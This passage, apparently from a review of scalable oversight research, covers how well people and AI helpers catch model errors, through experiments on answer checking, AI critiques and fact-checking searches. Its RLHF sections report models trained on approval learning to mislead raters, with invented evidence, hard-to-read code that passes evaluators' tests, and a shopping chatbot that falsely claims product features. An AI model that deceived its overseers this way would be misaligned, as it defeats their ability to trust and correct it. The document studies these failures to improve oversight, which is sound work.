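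Nearly all of the gap comes from answers that raters misjudged at first, and the benchmarks differ very little in the other two cells. Mathematical justifications were apparently more likely to contain something that could change a mistaken rater's mind, as the hypothesis predicts.

There are several reasons not to lean on this too hard. Because v_bal evens out difficulty by design, the equal scores on easy and hard mathematics are less of a surprise than they look. (The same adjustment applies to the factual benchmarks, however, so it cannot account for the gap between the two kinds.)

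A bigger problem is that the raters were language models, which can reproduce many of the facts that exam questions ask for and that most people don't know. The models also had to give their second verdict without any working, whereas a person could redo a sum on paper. For both reasons, the gap would probably be wider for people, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

The benchmarks also differ in ways unrelated to procedure and recall. The models chose from a list of options on the factual questions but wrote their own answers to the mathematics questions. Some MMLU questions need arithmetic. TruthfulQA's questions are written to elicit plausible mistakes, which makes the answers hard for raters to judge.

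The gap is less consistent in the four other models that Zhu and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on all five benchmarks. Qwen3, which has only 8 billion parameters, showed the reverse, scoring 0.52 on MATH500 and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 still did much better on MATH500 (0.83 and 0.77) than on any factual benchmark. The DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 results are weak evidence against the gap, because both models got no more than 2% of the MATH500 problems wrong, so half of each model's MATH500 score depends on very few errors.

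### Two repairs, each suited to one kind of question

If raters accept wrong factual answers because they lack a fact, a source should help them catch the error, but rewording the justification should not. Zhu and colleagues tested both by rewriting justifications without changing the final answer.

They first tested three changes to the style of the reasoning, which were setting it out in numbered steps, using formal and precise prose, and cutting repetition. All three lowered the score on GSM8K for every model, by as much as 0.08, and had small, inconsistent effects elsewhere. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, explanations that were easier to follow reduced false acceptance. Easier reading may not have helped the language models because they had to answer yes or no at once and so had no effort to save, whereas the people solving mazes were trying to save effort.

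Making justifications sound less certain did not help much either. The researchers used three measures of confidence to select the answers in which a model had least confidence, then rewrote them. The improvement was usually below 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging selected ones. The models' confidence was often a poor indicator of which answers were wrong.

Two other methods did better. The first, reflect-and-rephrase, generates several alternative answers to the same question. A model compares them with the original, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to show the doubtful steps. The second, oracle-rephrase, splits the justification into single claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fact-check each one. The rewritten justification carries a note beside every claim that the stronger model marked as incorrect or could not verify.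 The table shows the range of changes in v_bal across the three small models.

| Benchmark | Comparing alternative answers | Marking claims with an outside fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.027 to +0.083 | no test |
| MATH500 | +0.024 to +0.061 | no test |
| MMLU | 0.000 to +0.036 | +0.045 to +0.086 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.069 to +0.007 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Comparing alternatives helped every model in mathematics but had no consistent effect on factual questions. The fact-checker helped every model on those. The paper's explanation is close to the distinction between procedure and recall. It argues that a calculation or deduction can be checked for inconsistencies, so comparing several attempts gives a reliable sign of error. A factual justification breaks down into separate claims, each of which still needs verifying.

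On TruthfulQA, comparing alternatives increased false acceptance. The share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters later rejected fell by 10 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For Tulu it fell from 42% to about 20%. This is probably because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it in most of its alternative answers, and raters take the agreement as confirmation. Arithmetic mistakes are less likely to recur across a model's answers. Goldman's argument about the second expert applies to the repeated misconceptions, since an expert who would agree with the first whether or not the first was right adds no evidence.

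Nobody tried the fact-checker on mathematics, where it might have worked just as well. The results therefore support the claim that factual questions need information from outside the model more than any claim that mathematical questions don't. The fact-checker's notes also identified which claims were wrong, so the rater only had to believe the notes. An overseer who relies on such notes still has to ask whether the fact-checker is right.

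### Whether training and scale make errors easier to see

Zhu and colleagues conclude that better models do not produce answers that are easier to check. They followed Tulu and OLMo through the stages of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32% to 88% during post-training, but its balanced score there peaked at 0.85 after the imitation stage and ended at 0.84. Preference training also made some errors harder to spot. Of Tulu's wrong answers that raters had accepted at first, they rejected 60% after preference training, down from 72% before it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the answers more fluent, which removed signs that some were wrong.

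The paper's detailed figures support a narrower conclusion than its headline. They show that post-training made justifications more useful, but hardly at all for catching errors. From the raw model to the finished assistant, v_bal rose by between 0.05 and 0.13 for both models on all four benchmarks for which the paper gives figures. Almost all of that improvement came from raters getting better at recognising right answers. In all eight comparisons, the finished assistant's justification was more likely than the raw model's to change the mind of a rater who had at first correctly rejected an answer.

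Stronger models tended to score lower than weaker ones. On MMLU, raters who had accepted a wrong answer from one of the three small models changed their minds 32% to 48% of the time after reading the justification, compared with 5% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4.

These differences are large, but they may have causes other than persuasive writing. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so the errors it still makes are probably harder to detect however the justification is written. The scoring method could also have exaggerated the effect. A program read the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer and marked the answer wrong if it found no letter. If a model named the right option in an unexpected format, a rater who accepted it would count as having missed an error. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show raters equally hard errors from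 weak and strong models.

### People working with an AI on exam questions

Most evidence from human participants on factual questions comes from experiments in which people talk to a model before answering. The best known is the 2022 sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, although its assistant is long out of date. Four participants on each task answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and another 100 without.

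On MMLU, the participants and the assistant each scored 57% alone. With careful prompting, the assistant alone scored 66%, and participants working with the assistant scored 75%. On the stories that participants had no time to read in full, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, which scored 67% at best by itself. The authors found these results encouraging for scalable oversight but warned that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. One reason for caution was that participants could learn which methods worked because they saw the right answer after every question, and overseers of real systems seldom get that feedback.

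Participants' notes on the exam questions show that they came to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They therefore accepted many claims they could not check while doubting the kinds they could. This was sensible with that assistant, which was better at recalling facts than at arithmetic. But the authors also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check them. When the four combined votes gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

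For the stories, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer. There was no time to read the whole story, but the participant could check the claim by finding the quotation in the text.

None of these figures says how many of the assistant's errors people caught, and the improvement on MMLU does not require them to have caught any by examining its answers. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. That gives a score of 57%, which is what participants achieved alone. Now suppose the participant takes the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and the assistant is right on 57% of those questions too. The score becomes

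0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is almost exactly what people and assistant achieved together. The match could be a coincidence, since the assistant was probably weaker on questions that people found hard, and careful questioning may have made up the difference. But it shows that a team can beat both of its members without any real oversight.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found signs of this strategy. They also had data from a replication that the original team ran with a stronger model. The table gives the average number of messages a participant sent before answering.

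| Task | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| Stories, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Stories, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the exam questions, each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. On the stories, the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that participants in the original exam data did best when they sent no messages.

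The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy would not have worked on the stories, because nobody could know the answers without reading them. It would also stop working on exam questions once a model knew everything its overseer knew.

Hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, so the link between the two does not prove that people were deferring. People probably asked more when they were unsure, and were more often wrong for the same reason. The data do count against the idea that cross-examination was responsible for most of the success. If it had been, one might expect long conversations to do at least as well as short ones.

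### When people cannot rely on what they already know

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few participants would know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly 75% of the questions on each topic correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Each participant got three questions that the model had answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly.

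Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They gave a first estimate, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final estimate, all without using outside sources. Half of them also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer. In a second study, people could search the web, but on average they still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

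Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. It was 69% among participants who had not seen the two arguments and 73% among those who had. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

Participants caught some of the model's errors, but they rejected a larger number of its right answers. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, which made 192 of the 768 questions, and they got 72 of those right, or 38%. On the other 576 they must have been right about 82% of the time to reach 71% overall. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given a higher accuracy, 75%, but a lower average of the two rates, 0.5 compared with the participants' 0.60. Participants still caught fewer errors than they would have by flipping a coin, which would have been right on about half of the 192.

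The two arguments helped most when the model was wrong. In those cases, participants who had read both were right significantly more often than those who had not. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. The researchers had not planned the first comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. However, the final probabilities given by participants who had read the arguments were less accurate by the usual measure, the Brier score. That may be because the model was usually right, so trusting it tended to improve the score.

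The researchers also told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus, and knowing this made no significant difference. A larger reward had reduced false acceptance in the mazes, where people could find any error by looking harder. The hypothesis predicts that a reward would do little if these questions depended on facts that people lacked. The result is weak support, however, because the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated the participants' questioning became much more accurate on other questions, not on whether their own answers were right.

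### How people overcame a wrong model

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation and did not contradict itself afterwards. Four participants seem to have chosen the opposite of what they meant, one consulted an outside source against the rules, and one already knew the answer. Six learned nothing useful and were presumably lucky.

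In the remaining 40 conversations, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined what they had learned from several questions, or did both. The instructions had encouraged this by telling participants that the model tended not to contradict itself within a conversation and suggesting that they reset it and ask again.

These 40 cases count against a strict version of the hypothesis. People with no source, and presumably no knowledge of the subject in all but a few cases, still detected errors on about a fifth of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Anyone can ask the same question twice, and a contradiction between the answers proves that at least one is false, even to someone who cannot tell which.

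But the procedure tests whether the model is consistent, so it reveals an error only if the model's answers conflict. The researchers expect it to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving. GPT-3.5 was neither, and it often contradicted itself. On TruthfulQA, a model's repeated mistakes made raters more likely to accept a wrong answer, which suggests what would happen with a consistently wrong model. Recchia and colleagues also stress that their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tried and are little evidence about more demanding ones, such as longer debates.

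Results for each subject would have been especially informative because one of the subjects was Lojban. To write the Lojban questions, the researchers took a valid sentence from a random sentence generator and scrambled its words to make the wrong option. They then ran a parser, a program that applies the grammar, to confirm that only one of the two sentences was valid. Anyone with the rules can answer these questions by procedure, but a participant who has never seen the language has no rule to apply and depends on recall.

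People should have caught more errors in Lojban than in medicine if the subject of a question decided how easy it was to check, but about as many in both if the knowledge they lacked decided it. The paper does not report accuracy by subject, and its data could hardly distinguish between these explanations. The 192 wrong answers were spread over four subjects, so each would have only about 48, with a margin of error of some 14 percentage points. A better test would be to give half of the participants a short Lojban grammar and see whether they caught more errors than participants given only extra time.

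## What feedback training does with claims that raters cannot check

In RLHF, the developer trains the model on the raters' verdicts, so an error that raters regularly miss can become more common in later answers. An overseer who misses an error in ordinary use lets only one wrong answer through.

### How training spreads an error that raters miss

Raters approve outputs they cannot fault, whether or not the claims in them are true. The reward model therefore learns whatever features tend to go with approval, such as a clear layout, a confident tone or a correct sum. Training then gives the main model's outputs more of these features. It makes answers more accurate only where raters approve true answers more often than false ones.

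*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* is whether an output is correct, R_human is whether a rater with limited time judges it correct, and R_train is the automatic score used in place of the rater. Training raises R_train. R_human may rise too, because R_train reproduces the raters' weaknesses, but R* can stay the same.

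The approval rates in this table are invented to show how this could work.

| Answer | Approval rate when true | Approval rate when false |
|---|---|---|
| Procedurally checkable | 90% | 30% |
| Recall-dependent, confident | 80% | 80% |
| Recall-dependent, hedged | 50% | 50% |

Suppose that half of the model's answers to each kind of question are true, and that half of its recall-dependent answers, true and false alike, are confident. In a crude approximation of training, each round multiplies the share of every type of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After one round, the ratio of true to false answers among the checkable claims is 90 to 30, so 75% are true. After three rounds, 96% are true.

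After three rounds, still only half of the recall-dependent answers are true, but the share stated confidently has grown from 50% to 80%, and raters now approve 74% of these answers, up from 65%. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model had improved on both kinds of question.

In this example, raters approve true and false answers that depend on recall equally often, so training does not favor false ones. But if the true answer is often "I don't know", or something the rater would rather not hear, raters will approve false answers more often than true ones, and training will make the model less accurate.

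### A shop assistant and a buyer who cannot see the product

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set up a case of this kind. A chatbot advises a buyer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the buyer cannot. A larger language model played the buyer and chose between pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those choices. As training went on, the buyer's satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell. (A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had it, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0.)

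*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted the false claims that this training produced. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often the chatbot told the buyer that the product had the required feature.

| What the chatbot's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
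| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it believed. They concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting the features faithfully, rather than become confused about them.

This is a nearly pure example of a recall-dependent claim, and the effect is very large. However, the rater was a language model and the chatbot was small. The rates also cover only features that the buyer could not see, so they do not show whether training would also have affected claims the buyer could check, such as a displayed price.

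*RLHS* also tested a remedy in which the simulated buyer, before giving its verdict, learned whether the product it had chosen met the requirement. With this change, satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose together. Then 200 people shopped with one of two chatbots, trained with or without the change. Right after the conversation, they rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5. Once they knew whether their product was suitable, the average rating of the chatbot trained without the change fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The rate of regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the chatbot trained without the change and 23% for the other.

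As with Goldman's repaired air conditioner, the outcome lets the buyer check a claim that they could not test when the chatbot made it. The remedy works only if the outcome arrives before the rating, or if a simulation is accurate enough to replace it.

### Errors that raters had the means to find

Wen and colleagues' experiment is the best-known evidence that RLHF can make errors harder for people to catch, although its models are long out of date. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had access to the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

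The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had each written roughly two simple tests. The table compares the evaluators' performance before and after training. False acceptance is measured only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

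| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. The evaluators had not become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked out misleading fragments of the passage and contradicted itself less. In programming, it wrote tangled code that the evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program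 for the same problem failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

These results count against a simple distinction between procedure and recall. The evaluators had the passage or program in front of them and needed no outside facts, yet false acceptance rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. The answers were arguably not checkable by procedure in the time allowed, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but that means the evaluators lacked time rather than a fact.

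The reply works less well for programming, where people followed a sensible but incomplete procedure. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Training can apparently move errors to places that raters' checks miss, such as facts the raters do not know or inputs that nobody tests.

The reading results also have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could not have identified a right answer. During training, the main model was given only the first few hundred tokens, which left out the information needed for about 86–88% of the questions, so it could seldom work out the right answer.

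Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed at about 50%. A further run kept the newer model and the reasoning but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the main model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

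They reran only the general-reward version and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the new model's errors. They also found that the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun it. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training.

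The rerun partly fits the hypothesis, because the judge rewarded plausible arguments when it lacked the passage, and accuracy improved once it had the passage. But the main model received the passage at the same time and needed it to answer correctly. Giving the passage to only one model at a time could separate these effects.

### Confident style and factual errors

Other studies look at what makes raters approve a wrong answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten types of error, while other crowdworkers scored the same texts for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The people who scored quality may have missed the factual errors or thought them unimportant.

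In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was widest for assertive texts. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. A cautious tone therefore seems to make raters flag correct claims as errors, just as a confident tone makes them miss real errors.

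An assertive tone also made crowdworkers less likely to notice where a text misrepresented the material in the request. They could have found these errors by comparing the text with the request, without knowing anything about the subject. A confident style therefore seems to hide errors whether or not finding them takes subject knowledge, which is further evidence that raters' lack of knowledge is not the only cause of false acceptance.

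Quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This could mean that raters reward confidence or that good answers sound more confident. If raters do reward confidence, a reward model will learn to score it higher too.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that a weak model can get high ratings by copying a stronger model's style. They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and asked about 70 crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better. But training on this general collection of answers did not improve the models' accuracy on factual questions, and more of it sometimes reduced accuracy. One imitation explained a machine-learning method in the same list format as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely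 wrong.

The researchers suggest that crowdworkers missed such errors because they did not have expertise or much time, but the study cannot show which mattered more. The researchers had also removed programming prompts because crowdworkers could not review them reliably, so the study could not compare factual answers with code, which people can test by running it.

More recent work suggests that the amount of effort matters. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several models in three rounds and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This fits Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that preference training hid some errors by making every answer more fluent.

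### Critiques written by AI

A second AI can help by pointing out possible errors. If the administrator in the law office only feels unsure about a deadline, she has nothing specific to check, but she can open the file and look if the AI tells her that the proof of service has a different date on it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write such critiques of summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting was a video game. The story's last line mentions Minecraft, so a reader could confirm the critique in seconds.

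Some of the summaries contained an error that their human writers had planted and made hard to spot. Reviewers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw eight critiques by the model. The summary writers judged 73% of the objections valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when they had the critiques. The critiques therefore did not make reviewers noticeably less careful, but led them to raise more objections. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

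OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT still caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than they did. For naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

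McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors missed bugs, in order of importance: they wrote shorter reviews, they lacked knowledge of particular subjects such as specific Python libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. They rank missing knowledge above difficulty, as the hypothesis would suggest, but the ranking is their impression and not a measurement.

CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of the invented bugs, and together they found more problems than contractors working alone. The researchers could make CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more real bugs. They did not know which balance between invented and missed bugs would produce the best training data.

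### When the alleged flaw is a fact the rater does not know

Suppose the critic tells the administrator that a special rule shortens the deadline to 14 days. If she has a legal database, this helps her a great deal, because she can look up a rule the critic has named but could not search for every possible exception. Without a database, she cannot tell which of the two disagreeing AI systems is right. If she believes the critic whenever it sounds plausible, an invented rule will lead her to reject a correct deadline.

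McAleese and colleagues had this problem when they trained CriticGPT with RLHF, because contractors had to rate its critiques. They worried that contractors would struggle to validate obscure claims in a critique, and a critic trained on such ratings could learn to invent plausible flaws. They paid contractors to plant bugs in the code and then rate critiques of it, so that each rater knew at least one real flaw. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

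They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that the critic found many errors people had missed. However, the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and it measures how often contractors agreed with the critic, not how often the critic was right. A contractor who did not know the relevant fact might have been persuaded by an invented flaw.

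Google DeepMind ran the closest test of whether such help works for factual claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an automatic fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, and produced an explanation and a verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the crowdworkers.

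The fact-checker was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where it had low confidence. It got only 60.5% of them right, while the crowdworkers' majority vote got 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed crowdworkers different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Crowdworkers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right about 86% of the time when its overall verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the fact-checker was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Majority votes from crowdworkers who had this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

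A rater can read and judge a quotation from a web page but mostly has to take a verdict on trust. The results suggest that a critique about an unfamiliar fact helps more safely when it is given as evidence. But these crowdworkers could also search the web themselves, so the study does not show what happens when a rater has no source. Jain and colleagues also report accuracy without separating false acceptances from false alarms.

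The benefit did not last. In a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. A developer who adopts an assistant because it helps new raters would need to test it again as those raters gain experience.

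## Looking up what the overseer does not know

An overseer who does not know a fact can often look it up, as the administrator in the law office can when she has a legal database. But in some experiments, people who searched for information became more confident in false claims.

### The steps of a lookup

The administrator should begin with a single claim, such as "the limit for this kind of appeal is 30 days", because she can then work out that a court rule would settle it. Searching for the AI's whole answer would mostly return pages that resemble it.

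She then needs a source that is independent of the AI, unlike Goldman's second expert, who always follows the first. The court's own rules are independent of it. A second answer from the same model may not be, and a web page may not be either if its author copied an AI's answer.

Once she has the rule, she has to compare its wording and scope with the claim. The number 30 might appear in a rule about civil appeals when the client's appeal is another kind, or in a version that the court has since replaced. A reader who looked only for the number would accept the claim in either case.

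Sometimes the search finds nothing. Suppose she looks for the case that the AI named and gets no result. How much this should worry her depends on how likely the search was to find the case if it exists. Call that probability s. The search misses a real case with probability 1 − s and never finds an invented one, so an empty result multiplies the odds that the case is real by

(1 − s) / 1 = 1 − s.

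If an overseer is 90% sure that a case exists, then finds nothing with a general search engine that finds half of all real cases, she should still be about 82% sure. If she instead finds nothing in a database that holds 99% of them, she should be only about 8% sure.

People do not always treat an empty result this way. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), one participant was asked to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant read several Wikipedia passages, found a couple of tours and nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true. An overseer can guard against this by deciding before the search what an empty result would mean, and by marking the claim as unchecked if it would mean little.

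### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers look things up every day, and their habits differ from those of other educated readers. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying on two sites. One site belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants had ten minutes and could go anywhere online. The researchers scored the participants' conclusions about each site from 0 to 2. For the smaller group's site, every fact-checker scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the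 students 0.16. Half of the historians would not say which site was more reliable, and 60% of the students chose the smaller group's.

The fact-checkers left that site after about half a minute, on average, and opened new tabs to find out what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The historians took almost three times as long to leave, and two of them never did.

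Another task used a site about the minimum wage that presented itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, taking under three and a half minutes on average. Six historians did so in six minutes, and 40% of the students did so in seven.

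Seven of the ten historians, who evaluate sources for a living, took the references at the end of the bullying article as a sign that it was legitimate. Students trusted its headings, abstract and scientific tone. A language model can produce all of these features whether or not its answer is right.

The fact-checkers seem to have succeeded because they had a better procedure, with no sign that they knew more about paediatrics or wages. An overseer's ability to check claims may therefore depend partly on search skills, which people can learn. However, the study was small, and the researchers chose some sites that hid who was behind them, which favours people who leave the page. The study also tested judgements of sources, and an overseer who has used lateral reading to judge a website that an AI cites still has to check whether the website supports the claim.

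### How far fact-checkers agree

A lookup would be a poor test if skilled checkers often reached different conclusions about the same claim. Estimates of how often they agree vary widely, largely because researchers have compared different things.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations. Of the 749 Snopes claims the researchers found that PolitiFact had also checked, 69.6% had identical ratings and the other 228 had different ones. In 98 of the 228, the organisations used different rating scales, in 59 they focused on different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. After allowing for such differences, the researchers found one real contradiction.

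In one case, Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, but PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. They agreed on the facts but differed on how much credit to give a claim that was close to a true one.

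Other comparisons of news organisations fit this explanation. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found that *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on whether statements by Donald Trump were true, but only moderately on how deceptive they were. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) found that the same two organisations agreed well on plain truths and falsehoods, but less on ambiguous statements.

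Fact-checkers agree much less when they rate whole articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, all three professionals chose the same category for only 49.3% of articles, although at least two of them agreed on more than 90%. An article contains many claims, so two people can agree on every one and still rate the article differently. Review designers should therefore ask for a verdict on each claim before an overall score.

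These figures cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to check. Snopes and PolitiFact overlapped on about 6% of their claims, and in Lim's study only one statement in ten had a verdict from both of the organisations compared. Fact-checkers may avoid claims they do not expect to resolve, in which case agreement on a random sample would be lower.

### When searching makes people believe false news

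*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether recent news articles were true. The most common rating among professional fact-checkers counted as correct. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before judging, and required it in the fifth experiment. The table shows by how many percentage points searching raised the share of participants who rated an article as true.

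| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within two days of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within two days | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same people before and after, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
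| 5 | Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching mostly made people more likely to believe an article, whether it was true or false, so an experimenter who tested only true articles would have concluded that searching helps. The average of the two rates used earlier (the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted) rose by about one point in the first study and two in the fifth, and fell by one to three points in the others.

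In the second study, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading changed their verdict to true after searching. Of those who had wrongly rated it true, 5.8% changed their verdict to false or misleading.

The fifth study suggests why. A browser extension recorded its participants' Google results. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The study did not assign people to good or bad results, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the pattern fits a data void, a topic on which a search engine returns little except poor sources that repeat one another.

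The wording of the search mattered too. Searches that used the headline or web address of a false article returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One headline warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

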